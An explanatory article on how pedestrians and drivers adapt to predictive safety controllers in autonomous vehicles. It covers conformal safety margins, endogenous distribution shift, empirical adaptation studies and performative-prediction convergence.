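# When Other Agents Adapt to a Safety Controller That Predicts Them

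## What a predictive safety controller promises and how adaptation breaks it

A predictive safety controller is the part of an autonomous system that forecasts what nearby people, vehicles or AI agents will do and restricts the system's actions so that harm stays unlikely under that forecast. Engineers design such controllers for self-driving cars, service robots and drones. The ego agent is the machine being controlled. A reactive agent is a person, vehicle or AI system whose behaviour depends on what the ego agent does. Nearly everyone a car meets on a street is a reactive agent.

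The safety guarantee for such a controller is often statistical. Engineers record many encounters, measure the forecast's error in each, and have the controller keep enough extra distance to cover nearly all of those errors. This works as long as future encounters resemble the recorded ones. But a car with a new controller drives differently from the car that gathered the records, and the people around it respond to the difference.

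### Forecast, margin and planner

A self-driving car approaches a pedestrian who is walking along the kerb and may cross. Its controller has a forecast, a safety margin and a planner, and *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) describes a typical way of combining them.

The forecast comes from a learned model that takes the pedestrian's positions up to now and predicts their position at each of the next several time steps. Binny and Dixit use a recurrent neural network that feeds each predicted position back in to get the next one, though any predictor could take its place. The safety margin is a distance that allows for errors in the forecast. The planner searches for the sequence of steering and acceleration commands over the same time steps that minimizes its objective function while keeping the car at least that distance from the pedestrian's predicted positions. The car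 carries out only the start of this plan before the planner searches again with fresh observations, a method called model predictive control.

None of the parts gives a guarantee alone. Suppose the car must stay at least 1 metre from the real pedestrian, and the margin is 1.4 metres. The planner then keeps the car at least 2.4 metres from the *predicted* pedestrian at every step. If the real pedestrian is within 1.4 metres of the prediction, the gap cannot fall below 1 metre. So the chance of a safe encounter is at least the chance that the real pedestrian stays within 1.4 metres of the prediction at every step. That second chance is called the coverage, so with 90% coverage, at least 90% of encounters are safe.

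The guarantee has one condition: the planner must find a plan that obeys the rule. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) states this explicitly. On a narrow street with a wide margin, there may be no such plan.

### How split conformal prediction sets the margin

A bound such as 1.4 metres usually comes from split conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a record of past errors to bound the next one. Engineers split the data, training the forecaster on one part and holding back the remaining N encounters.

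They run the forecaster on each held-back encounter and record the encounter's error score, which is the largest gap at any moment between the pedestrian's actual and predicted positions. They sort the N scores from smallest to largest and choose a tolerated failure rate α. The margin is the score at rank ⌈(N+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

With N = 99 and α = 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the margin is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 1.4 metres, the car keeps 1.4 metres of slack.

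This works because the next encounter's error, if it is no different in kind from the 99 old ones, is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks among them all. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, it is no larger than the 90th smallest old error, which is the margin. The "+1" in the formula counts the new error. It also explains why very small records are useless. With α = 0.1 and only eight encounters, the margin would be the ninth smallest of eight errors, which doesn't exist, so the margin has to be infinite.

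The argument doesn't require a good forecaster or errors that follow a bell curve. A poor forecaster only makes the margin wider. This is the main reason the method appeals to engineers who have no reliable theory of how pedestrians behave.

The argument does require exchangeability, the assumption that past and future cases could be swapped without changing their joint probabilities. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are always exchangeable. Exchangeability makes the 100 ranks equally likely. If new encounters tend to produce larger errors than old ones, the new error is more likely to rank near the top, and the chance that it is no larger than the 90th-place error falls below 90%. In an example from Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, records of people crossing in front of a slow car are not exchangeable with a scene in which the car accelerates.

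Even when exchangeability holds, the 90% is an average over possible sets of calibration records as well as over the next encounter, as Binny and Dixit point out, but a real firm has only one set. With 99 records, the true coverage varies from set to set, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so a firm could easily hold a margin that covers 86% of encounters. Binny and Dixit therefore use a version that holds, with a chosen confidence, for the dataset in hand. The 90% is also an average over people. A group that is rare in the records and hard to predict, perhaps small children, can be covered much less often while the overall figure stays correct.

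### The margin changes the behaviour that set it

The pedestrian in the conformal argument was a passive source of errors. A more honest description couples the two parties. Let x be the car's state (its position and speed, say), u its control input, and y the pedestrian's state. Following Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, from one time step to the next

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = g(yₜ, xₜ, uₜ, νₜ)

where ν stands for the pedestrian's own intentions, which the car cannot observe and which the model treats as random. The whole difficulty sits in the second line. The pedestrian's next state depends on the car's state and on the car's action. Strike xₜ and uₜ out of g and the car could do as it liked without affecting the error scores. That is the world in which the conformal guarantee is a theorem.

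When pedestrians react to the car, the reasoning behind its safety margin becomes circular. The margin limits which plans the car may follow, the chosen plan affects what pedestrians do, and their behavior determines the forecast errors from which engineers compute the margin. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. Binny and Dixit show how it arises in ordinary engineering practice. Engineers first collect records with a car that keeps no margin, because no one has computed one yet. They then compute the margin and switch it on. The car now leaves more room and other agents respond to that, so the old records no longer describe how they behave around it. Binny and Dixit call this endogenous distribution shift, meaning a change in the data caused by the system's own controller. It happens even when every calculation is correct. The natural remedy is to collect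 new records, but these yield a new margin, which changes the car's behavior again. Whether such repeated updates ever settle has to be shown separately.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a pedestrian who walks at a steady speed but also veers away from the car. The speed of this avoidance motion equals the walking speed at a distance of 1 unit and twice the walking speed at zero distance. They deliberately left this reaction out of their forecaster. Using split conformal prediction with a 90% coverage target, they set a margin from data on pedestrians who did not react to the car. When they used that margin among pedestrians who did react, coverage fell to nearly zero. The margin was about 0.54 units, while methods that allowed for the reaction settled near 0.78.

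This is a harsh test, since the forecaster took no account of the effect being tested. The low coverage removes the basis for claiming 90%, but it doesn't imply a high collision rate, because these pedestrians move away from the car and someone who leaves the tube by backing off may be in no danger. In a second simulation, with one drone flying among five others, the same stale method had no collisions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other drones having been trained among collision-averse drones, so that a change in the ego drone's policy affected them very little. The circularity is present in both simulations, and the damage it does depends on how strongly the other agents respond.

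### Reaction, learning and exploitation

"The others respond" covers at least three different things, and they damage different parts of the guarantee.

Reaction happens within one encounter. The car slows, and the pedestrian sees this and steps out. The pedestrian has the same habits as last year and would have stepped out in front of any car that slowed like that. Because of such reactions, a margin calibrated on one controller does not carry over to another. Reaction does not harm a controller that engineers calibrate on its own encounters and then leave unchanged, because the error scores already include the reactions.

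Learning happens across encounters. Over some months, the residents of a district discover that these cars always stop, and they begin to cross earlier and look less. Their behaviour can change even if the controller does not. Exchangeability then fails even within the records, because pedestrians behave differently in the five-thousandth encounter than in the fifth. Recalibrating on fresh data helps, but the data describe people as they were during the weeks of collection.

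Deliberate exploitation means choosing behaviour for its effect on the controller. A pedestrian steps off the kerb to make the car stop, or the software in a rival vehicle picks the manoeuvre that the forecaster handles worst. The failure rate α then no longer describes how often failures occur, because a rate of 10% assumes that no one is selecting the bad cases, and an opponent who can find them can present them every time. Exploitation can also keep the car from completing its trip without violating the safety claim, since a car that is repeatedly made to stop hurts no one but doesn't get its passenger across town.

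Exploitation differs from the other two partly in intent, but *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on predictions that change what they predict, shows why intent is not enough to separate them. When a navigation service names the fastest route, drivers crowd onto it and it stops being the fastest, though none of them meant to fool anybody. Loan applicants who rearrange their finances to get a better score from a credit model do mean to. Both cases can be described formally by a distribution map, a function from the deployed predictor to the distribution of behaviour it brings about. The difference still matters to an engineer who has to vouch for a margin, because last month's drivers are some guide to next month's, while an opponent who is still searching for a weakness may not have shown it yet. Real cases will be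 harder to classify. A taxi driver who learns over a summer that the cars give way, and then cuts in front of them on purpose, has moved from learning to exploitation without any clear moment of change.

### Best responses and who commits first

In game theory, an agent's best response is the action that serves it best, given what the others do. For example, a car and a pedestrian at a narrow crossing can each go or wait. If the car waits, the pedestrian's best response is to go, and if the pedestrian goes, the car's best response is to wait. This is an equilibrium because neither gains by changing its action alone. There is a second equilibrium, in which the car goes and the pedestrian waits. So knowing that agents have adjusted to each other and reached an equilibrium is not enough to tell which one they reached or whether it is a good one.

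In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a policy and the followers then respond to it. This often describes a safety controller better than a game of simultaneous moves does, since a firm ships its software and other road users adapt afterwards. A firm whose car always waits has committed to waiting, so a pedestrian who knows this has little reason to wait. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, describe deploying a predictor in the same terms. The leader's best commitment is the predictor with the lowest loss when each predictor is judged on the behaviour it causes. A predictor is performatively stable if no other predictor has lower loss on the behaviour its deployment causes. This is an equilibrium condition, and a predictor that meets it may still have higher loss than the best commitment.

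### What economists had already worked out

The economist Oskar Morgenstern addressed this question in a 1928 thesis, arguing that accurate public forecasts of the economy were impossible because people who hear a forecast act on it and so change the outcome. If the forecaster corrects for their reaction and publishes a new forecast, people react to that one too, and so on without end.

*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) answered him, as did a paper by Herbert Simon on election forecasts the same year. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell the argument in its simplest form. Let the forecast be a number from 0 to 1, and let R give the outcome, also from 0 to 1, that follows when the forecast is made public. The outcome cannot be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1. If R is continuous, so that small changes in the forecast never make the outcome jump,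 then the outcome must equal the forecast for at least one value, and that forecast comes true even though people react to it.

The theorem shows that a correct public forecast can exist, but it doesn't give a procedure for finding one. To find it, a forecaster has to know R, including how far people will believe the announcement. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, observes that a correct public forecast might exist even if nobody can ever discover it. When the philosopher Roger Buck read the theorem as a claim that successive corrections eventually catch up with the public, Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, replied that he had misunderstood it. Likewise, the existence of a self-consistent margin is no evidence that repeated recalibration will reach it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, later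 found that under uncertainty a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in well-behaved economies, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster who may randomise can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, even when outcomes jump, provided the predictions affect only the outcomes and not the features they are based on. But Perdomo also showed that such predictions can pass every calibration test yet explain none of the variation in outcomes.

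A safety margin is easier to get right than a price forecast, because it can be larger than the error it has to cover. Suppose pedestrians dodge about when the margin is under 1 metre, causing prediction errors of 1.5 metres, and walk steadily when it is 1 metre or more, causing errors of 0.5 metres. No margin equals the error it causes, because the error drops from 1.5 to 0.5 metres as soon as the margin reaches 1 metre. But a 1-metre margin still covers the 0.5-metre error that results.

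The economist Robert Lucas came closest to describing the problem that controller designers face. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), he criticised the use of large statistical models of the economy to compare policies, including models which implied that permanent inflation would permanently lower unemployment. Such a model estimates fixed parameters for how households and firms behave, then simulates a new policy with the same parameters. Lucas objected that the parameters summarise people's decisions, which depend on the policy they expect, so a new policy changes the parameters. In his example of a tax credit for investment, a credit that firms expect to end soon moves investment about seven times as much as one they expect to last. A model fitted under one set of expectations and applied under the other would be badly wrong, however well it had tracked the past. The same applies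 to a pedestrian forecaster that scores very well on held-back data from the old controller but is then used with a new one.

Lucas thought there was some hope of estimating how behaviour will shift when a government announces a rule and people understand it. But when policy changes without announcement, people discover the change only gradually, and he expected that no model could forecast their behaviour in the meantime. A software update to a fleet of cars looks much more like the unannounced case, because pedestrians learn about it by stepping into the road.

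## Measuring whether, and how fast, others adapt

A designer who accepts that people will respond to a new controller still needs to know how much their behaviour will change and how long the change will take. The first quantity is the sensitivity, an upper bound on how much others' behaviour changes per unit of change in the controller. For a safety margin, it is a slope, the number of metres by which forecast errors grow for each metre added to the margin.

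Theory alone gives a poor estimate of the response. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive a bound on it from the equations of motion, but the bound grows exponentially with the number of time steps in the plan, and they concede that it can be far too cautious even for plans of moderate length. Engineers therefore have to measure the slope. Evidence on how people treat autonomous cars gives some idea of what they will find.

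### Why a car that always stops invites people to cross

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) models crossing the street as a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Against a human driver, the pedestrian usually gives way, even with the right of way, because the pedestrian has far more to lose from a collision and the driver might be drunk or looking elsewhere. If software that obeys the law and brakes for people is driving instead, the pedestrian wins because the car gives way.

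In a simplified version of Millard-Ball's game, let p be the chance that the oncoming car fails to stop, b the value of crossing now instead of waiting, and c the harm of being hit. Stepping out is better than waiting when (1 − p)b is larger than pc, or equivalently when p is below b/(b + c). If being hit is a million times as bad as waiting, the pedestrian should step out only when p is below about one in a million. Few human drivers are that reliable, but a pedestrian who comes to believe that the self-driving car is that reliable has no reason to wait.

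In a post about *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Millard-Ball limits the article's claim to streets where sight lines and speeds leave the car enough room to brake. On those streets, pedestrians have a reason to act unpredictably, since one step off the kerb may be enough to slow the car. This matters for a safety margin because unpredictable walking makes forecast errors large.

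The argument compares two settled states, not the transition between them. The change is in p, a belief that people must form from experience, news, or seeing others cross. The argument was also untested at first. When UC Santa Cruz's *driving change* profiled the work, Millard-Ball had not yet managed to step out in front of an autonomous car.

In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) have since played the game with a real vehicle and 27 pedestrians, who each made 20 crossings. Whenever the vehicle and a pedestrian were on course to collide, the vehicle chose at random between full and half speed, with probabilities from the game's equilibrium, so there was always some chance it would not yield. Pedestrians got through first in 57% of these conflicts. This is little evidence of how assertive people are, because the experimenter started the vehicle closer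 after each pedestrian win and further away after each loss, which pulls the result towards an even split. The same adjustment would hide any learning over the 20 crossings.

The vehicle moved at only 0.2 metres per second, and a passenger held a switch that cut its power. The model fitted the pedestrians' choices best when a collision counted as no worse than a 3-second delay. The passenger made three emergency stops, and each time the pedestrian said afterwards that they had been testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive if the car had been empty. Three people are too few to generalise from, but they behaved as Millard-Ball's model predicts people will when they are sure the car will stop.

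### Thirty-six encounters with the same car

The clearest evidence that people change over repeated encounters comes from an experiment in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022). Their later journal article, *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), reports the same experiment with fuller statistics. Participants shared a simulated road with an autonomous car on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout, 12 times each, in a randomised, balanced order.

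The car treated every encounter as a separate Stackelberg game with itself as the leader, and used a model to predict the driver's best response. Its objective was to slow the driver down without a crash. For example, it would merge into the driver's lane when the model predicted that this would make the driver brake. The prediction was the same in the thirty-sixth encounter as in the first. Participants earned points for progressing along the road, staying on it and avoiding collisions, and they could see their score.

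Of 63 people who signed up online, 45 passed a check that they had understood the instructions. They watched an animation of the start of each encounter and chose from a menu whether to yield or try to pass. They passed the car significantly more often in the last encounter than in the first (Z = −5.798, p < .001). The increase was significant on the highway (Z = −4.583) and at the intersection (Z = −3.838), but not at the roundabout (Z = −1.155, p = .248). Few people had yielded at the roundabout in the first encounter, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way, so yielding had little room to decrease. Dividing each Z by the square root of the number of drivers gives a rough effect size of 0.68 on the highway, 0.57 at the intersection and 0.17 at the roundabout, where 0.5 usually counts as large.

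Another ten people drove with a steering wheel and pedals. The experimenters measured how far each driver got along the road, since a driver who never gives way gets furthest. Drivers got further in the last encounter than in the first (t(29) = −5.952, p < .001), and progress rose in all three settings. The roundabout, where behavior stayed flat in the online study, gave the strongest result (t(9) = −5.6, against −2.4 on the highway and −3.1 at the intersection). Pedals can capture a driver yielding slightly less, which a menu with two options would miss.

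Sagheb and colleagues say that the online participants learned to ignore the car, while the drivers at the wheel learned to anticipate it and get out of its way. They cite an earlier experiment by Cooper and colleagues (2019) in which robots also lost their influence quickly, and they then tested remedies, such as making the car less predictable. This matters for a safety controller because a model of human reactions that worked at the start was out of date after a few dozen encounters, even though the car had not changed.

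The study shows that people adapt in a setting like this one, but not how fast they would adapt on real streets. Participants risked only points, and someone who would cut past a car for points might not do so with a child in the back seat. Ten drivers is a very small sample, and the pooled test treats each driver's three results as if they came from three different people, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. There was also no comparison group that met an ordinary car 36 times. The experimenters did have the drivers practise alone until they reached expert scores, which rules out simple clumsiness at the start. But drivers can't learn on an empty road how to handle a car that keeps merging in front of them, so some of the change may be skill at close encounters in general.

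### What road records and simulators show

If drivers on real roads have learned that autonomous cars give way, they should cut in more closely in front of them. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, looked for this in 25,906 short recordings made by Waymo's self-driving cars. Human drivers cut in front of the Waymo car 706 times and in front of other human drivers nearby 3,172 times. The median gap was 7.58 metres for the Waymo car and 9.57 metres for the human drivers. The difference remained when they compared only cases at similar speeds (7.51 against 9.25 metres).

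The two-metre difference is small relative to how widely the gaps vary (Cohen's d = −0.224, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium). It also doesn't hold for the most dangerous cut-ins, those with gaps under 5 metres, which made up 9.1% of cut-ins in front of the Waymo car and 14.4% of those in front of human drivers. The car cutting in was typically about 7 km/h faster than the Waymo car behind it, so the gap was usually opening. It was closing at the moment of entry in only 61 of the 706 cases. Alhuraish and colleagues treat the higher speed as a sign that drivers expect the Waymo car to accommodate them. That may be right, but pulling away from a slower car is also an ordinary and fairly safe way to change lanes.

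They offer two explanations for the shorter gaps. Drivers may be exploiting a car that they know won't contest the space, or they may have noticed that it brakes smoothly and concluded, correctly, that a shorter gap in front of it is safe. The gaps may also be shorter without any adaptation, because a Waymo car leaves a longer space ahead of itself than most drivers do, which changes which gaps are available and who takes them. The recordings don't follow any driver over time, so they can't show that anyone learned anything.

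Alhuraish and colleagues cite two other studies with consistent results on following distance. Wen and colleagues found that human drivers in Waymo's recordings left shorter time gaps behind an autonomous car than behind a human driver, and Rahmati and colleagues measured a similar reduction behind an instrumented car.

*In the driver's mind* (Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov, 2024) reports the best-controlled null result. Thirty people in a driving simulator made 3,438 decisions about whether to overtake a slow car as another vehicle came towards them. In one session they knew the oncoming vehicle was autonomous, and in the other they believed the experimenter was driving it, because the experimenter sat beside them at a second, disconnected steering wheel. The same program drove the vehicle in both sessions. Willingness to overtake did not differ significantly between the sessions (p = 0.29).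 The estimated odds of overtaking were 13% higher against the supposed human, with a 95% interval from roughly 11% lower to 43% higher, so the experiment rules out a large effect but not a modest one. Individuals also differed considerably, and an average near zero could hide people who respond in opposite directions.

Because the vehicle behaved identically in both sessions, this experiment isolates the effect of the label, which was very small. Mohammad and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in earlier research. Drivers accepted smaller gaps in front of autonomous cars in two experiments, one by Soni and colleagues and one by Trende and colleagues, and in both the experimenters had told them beforehand how such cars behave. Three studies that gave no such briefing found no difference. This suggests that people respond to what they expect the car to do, and that the word "autonomous" creates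 no particular expectation until someone explains how the car behaves or they learn it from experience.

The direction of the response also depends on that expectation. Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2022), in *Gap Acceptance Behavior at Priority Intersections*, found that drivers merging in front of recognisable autonomous cars needed a larger gap when those cars drove aggressively than when they drove defensively. So a firm can't use a competitor's measurement unless its cars drive like the competitor's. Adaptation affects traffic delays as well as safety. *Incorporating Behavioral Adaptation of Human Drivers in Predicting Traffic Efficiency*, a later simulator study of the same kind of junction, found that a forecast that ignored such adaptation underestimated delays on the minor road by up to 75%.

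### Why driving logs cannot supply the slope

All these studies compare one kind of car with another, but a designer needs to know what happens when the same car changes its margin. The fleet's existing records may not reliably show this, though they are an obvious place to look.

Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that autonomous cars respond to the shorter gaps by adding a buffer of at least 2 metres. A longer buffer might invite more cut-ins, but we can't tell from their data, because all 706 cut-ins happened in front of a car running the existing software. Measuring how drivers adapt would require data from at least two different margins.

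Records in which the distance does vary look more useful but are more misleading, because the planner had a reason for varying it. If a car keeps a margin of 1 metre near schools and half a metre elsewhere, the log will show larger errors at larger margins even if no child reacts to the car, because children are harder to predict than adults. The bias can also run the other way. If the car keeps its widest margins on quiet roads, where people walk in straight lines, the log may show no slope even though the real one is steep. Comparing the months before and after a software update avoids this problem, but the season and the roadworks will also have changed, and quite possibly the forecaster.

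Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no research that has built a distribution map from real deployments. They point out that such a map would cover only deployed models and could be expensive or unethical to collect. A safety margin is an easier case than most because it is one number, whereas a predictor may have millions of parameters. Testing a handful of settings can therefore trace out the part of the map that matters.

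### Estimating the slope by experiment

To remedy this, engineers freeze the forecaster and the definition of its error, pick two or more margins, and assign them at random, so that schools, weather and time of day affect each group equally. For each margin, they then find the 90th-percentile error, the value that 90% of the errors do not exceed. Any systematic difference between the groups comes from the margin.

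Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the 90th-percentile error is 0.60 metres when the margin is 0.5 metres and 0.80 metres when the margin is 1.0 metre. The slope is

(0.80 − 0.60) / (1.0 − 0.5) = 0.4

Each metre added to the margin also adds 0.4 metres of error, so a designer who added half a metre gained only 0.3 metres of real protection. Pedestrians became harder to predict around a car that kept more distance, perhaps because some took the extra room as an invitation to cross while others waited as before. The smaller margin also fails to cover its own errors, which are 0.60 metres against a margin of 0.5. A team should therefore run the smaller-margin half of the trial on a closed track or with a safety driver, or compare only margins that are already generous.

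The estimate is noisier than it looks, because a 90th percentile depends on the few worst encounters. Its standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / n) divided by the density of errors around that percentile, where n is the number of encounters. Say that one encounter in 200 falls within any given centimetre there. With 1,000 independent encounters at each margin, the 95% interval for the slope runs from about 0.29 to 0.51. With 100 at each, it runs from 0.07 to 0.73, which is close to knowing nothing. Since sensitivity is meant to be an upper bound, the number to carry into a safety argument is the top of the interval, 0.51, and not the estimate of 0.4. (How to use it in setting the next margin is a separate matter.)

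Testing only two margins can also miss a steep stretch between them. If the error at 0.75 metres turned out to be 0.78, the slope would be 0.72 over the first quarter-metre and 0.08 over the second, and the average of 0.4 would describe neither. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest testing a grid of margins and taking the largest slope between any pair. They do this separately for the margin's effect on the car's plan and its effect on the other agents' movements. Under mild conditions, the result is a valid upper bound at a chosen confidence level, but using it lowers the confidence of the overall guarantee. If the margin alone would hold with 95% confidence and the sensitivity estimate has 95% confidence, the two together have 90%. A finer grid can make the estimate worse, because dividing the same noise by a smaller step produces larger errors in the slopes, and the procedure selects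 the largest slope.

In a simulation, a programmer can run the same pedestrian, with the same intentions, against every margin in turn. But a real pedestrian meets one margin at a time and remembers it, which can change how they respond to the next.

### How long to wait

Memory affects what a trial should randomise. If each car draws a new margin at every encounter, the trial measures how people react within an encounter. It can't measure learning, because nobody can learn that these cars leave a metre when half of them leave half a metre. People adapt to the mixture instead. To measure learning, a firm has to assign each district one margin at random and keep it fixed for months. This is much more expensive, because the sample size is then closer to the number of districts than to the number of encounters, even if two districts produce ten thousand encounters.

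It also explains why a short trial usually understates the slope. In the first week, people respond to a wider margin with habits they formed around human drivers or the old software, and they have barely begun to respond to what they know the car will do. Sagheb and colleagues included 36 encounters in one experiment. A resident who meets a test car once a week needs more than eight months to have as many, and during a small pilot most people will meet one far less often than that. The briefing effect also suggests that short trials understate the slope, because participants who haven't yet formed an expectation of the car treat it like any other vehicle. A trial that ends at that point will show little response.

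Short trials don't always understate the response, however. An unfamiliar vehicle may make people unusually careful or curious, and that part of the response fades with time. In the study by Sagheb and colleagues, drivers yielded to the car less as time went on. A one-day trial would have correctly measured how much they yielded that day but overestimated how much they would yield over the following month.

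The usual theory of performative prediction relies on a distribution map, which, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, describes behaviour only after people have stopped adjusting and does not specify how long that takes. They expect traffic to settle within hours of a change in navigation advice, whereas loan applicants may take years to work out a new credit model. To describe behaviour while people are still adjusting, Brown and colleagues replaced the distribution map with a transition map, in which next month's behaviour depends on both the deployed system and this month's behaviour.

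In practice this means measuring the slope more than once. Suppose a firm repeats its district trial for three months and gets 0.40, 0.50 and 0.58. The increases are 0.10 and then 0.08, so the second is four-fifths of the first. If that pattern continues, the slope will level off at 0.40 + 0.10/(1 − 0.8) = 0.90, more than twice the first month's figure. This forecast is very sensitive to error in the readings. If the last reading were 0.56, the limit would fall to 0.65, and if it were 0.60, the increases would be equal and the slope would have no limit. The three readings do show that people were still adapting when the trial ended, so 0.58 is not yet safe to use as an upper bound. The firm has to keep the districts on their assigned margins until several readings in a row agree to within their error. It also has to measure again if the fleet grows, since people who meet the car every day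 may learn things about it that they didn't learn when they met it once a month.

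## Checking whether the feedback is weak enough for a guarantee

Once a firm has measured how strongly people respond to its safety margin, it can work out whether repeated recalibration will ever settle. Suppose the firm resets the margin every three months to the 90th-percentile error of the previous three, and a margin of m metres leads to an error of 0.4 + 0.5m. (A slope of 0.5 is about the upper bound from the invented trial.) Then

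next margin = 0.4 + 0.5 × current margin

A car that starts with no margin gets 0.4 metres at the first update, then 0.6, 0.7, 0.75 and 0.775. The margin approaches 0.8 metres, where the next margin equals the current one. The gap to 0.8 metres halves at each update because the slope is one half.

With a slope of 1.1, the margins are 0.4, 0.84, 1.32 and 1.86 metres. Each increase is 10% larger than the one before, and the margin keeps growing until the planner can't find a path through the street.

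A negative slope means people become easier to predict as the car leaves more room. If the error is 2.1 − 1.1m, a margin of exactly 1 metre produces an error of 1 metre, so the margin stays the same. But a firm that starts at 1.1 metres and resets its margin to each new error gets 0.89, then 1.12, 0.87 and 1.15, moving further from 1 metre each time.

Recalibration therefore settles if the slope is between −1 and 1. Outside that range, moving only halfway to each newly calculated margin can help if the slope is below −1, but not if it is above 1. With a slope of −1.1, a firm that moves halfway goes from 1.1 metres to 0.995, and the swings die out almost at once. With a slope of 1.1, its margins still grow without limit, only more slowly.

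### Stable and optimal predictors

The general theory behind this check is performative prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner introduced it in 2020 with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, in an earlier paper under the same title, *Performative Prediction*. It applies to any predictor with adjustable parameters θ. The distribution map D gives the distribution of behaviour, D(θ), that follows when someone deploys θ. The performative risk of θ is its average loss on that behaviour:

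PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here Z is one observed case and ℓ is the loss, which measures how wrong the prediction is. The parameters appear twice because they affect both the prediction and the behaviour. A performatively optimal predictor has the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable predictor has the lowest loss of any predictor on the behaviour that it causes. Neither property implies the other.

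Repeated retraining is a search for a stable predictor, meaning one that retraining leaves unchanged. A firm deploys θₜ, collects data from D(θₜ), fits the best predictor to those data and deploys the result as θₜ₊₁.

The paper's worked example is a biased coin, which can stand for a pedestrian. Let x be 1 if the pedestrian faces the road and −1 if they face away. The controller predicts that they will cross with probability ½ + θx, and the true probability is ½ + μx + εθx. Here μ is the effect of posture on the probability of crossing, regardless of what the car does. The strength of the feedback is ε. Feedback occurs because a car that expects someone to cross slows down, which makes crossing more attractive. Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2 and the loss is squared error.

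A firm that ignores the feedback sets θ = 0.2 and predicts that 70% of people facing the road will cross. After deployment, 74% do. Retraining repeatedly on new data gives θ = 0.24, then 0.248 and 0.2496, approaching the stable value μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. At that value, the firm correctly predicts that 75% will cross.

The optimal θ is higher than the stable value of 0.25. The performative risk is ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is smallest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.333. This predictor gives an 83% chance of crossing when the true chance is 77%. It still has a lower loss (0.183, against 0.188 for the stable predictor and 0.194 for the one that ignores feedback), because the exaggerated forecast pushes people towards more uniform behaviour, which is easier to predict. Retraining can't settle at this optimum, because the best fit to the data that θ = 0.333 produces is 0.267, and further rounds lead back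 to 0.25. A later section on the quality of the settled state covers how far apart the stable and optimal solutions can be, and which one a safety engineer should want.

### When retraining converges

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives a condition under which retraining reaches a stable predictor from any starting point. The sensitivity ε limits how far behaviour shifts per unit change in the parameters, measured by earth mover's distance, which is the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The smoothness β limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change. The strong convexity γ is a minimum on how sharply the loss curves upwards. If ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable predictor, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ.

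The proof starts with two predictors a distance d apart. The behaviour they cause differs by at most εd, which changes the gradient of the average loss by at most βεd. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, its lowest point moves by at most βεd/γ. So after one round the two predictors are at most (εβ/γ)d apart. If εβ/γ is below 1, the distance shrinks by at least this factor every round, so all starting points lead to the same predictor. For squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1, as in the margin rule.

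Even when the factor is below 1, its size affects how quickly the margin settles. With a factor of 0.5, a margin that starts 0.8 metres from its settled value is within a centimetre after 7 updates. With a factor of 0.9, this takes 42 updates. If people need three months to adjust to each update, the firm waits 21 months with a factor of 0.5 and more than ten years with a factor of 0.9. Kehrenberg and colleagues suspect that methods like repeated retraining are viable only where samples are easy to get, which in practice means in a simulator.

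Retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing, and Perdomo and colleagues give a counterexample for each. In the simplest, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is ½ or more and 1 if it is less. An example is a car that sounds a warning whenever it puts the chance of a crossing at ½ or more, and a pedestrian who crosses unless warned. Retraining after a crossing gives a forecast of 1, so the car sounds the warning and the pedestrian doesn't cross. Retraining after that gives a forecast of 0, so the pedestrian crosses again, and the forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 forever. No stable predictor exists because behaviour jumps at ½, which also means that no finite sensitivity describes it.

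In another counterexample, updates fail to settle however weak the feedback is. The outcome is y = εθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the loss is proportional to yθ. With y held fixed, this loss is a straight line in θ, so its lowest point is at one end of the range. If y is positive, the best fit is −1, which makes y negative, and then the best fit is 1. The fit keeps jumping between the two ends even though people barely react to it. The same can happen to a planner that picks the lowest-scoring of several very different routes, where a tiny change in the forecast may flip the choice. Low sensitivity is therefore not enough to show that updates will settle. The designer also needs to know that the controller responds gradually to new data.

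In a third counterexample, the loss is well behaved but the sensitivity is too high. The outcome is 1 + εθ and the loss is squared error, which gives the margin rule with a different constant. When ε = 1, there is no stable predictor. When ε is above 1, the parameters diverge unless they start exactly at the fixed point.

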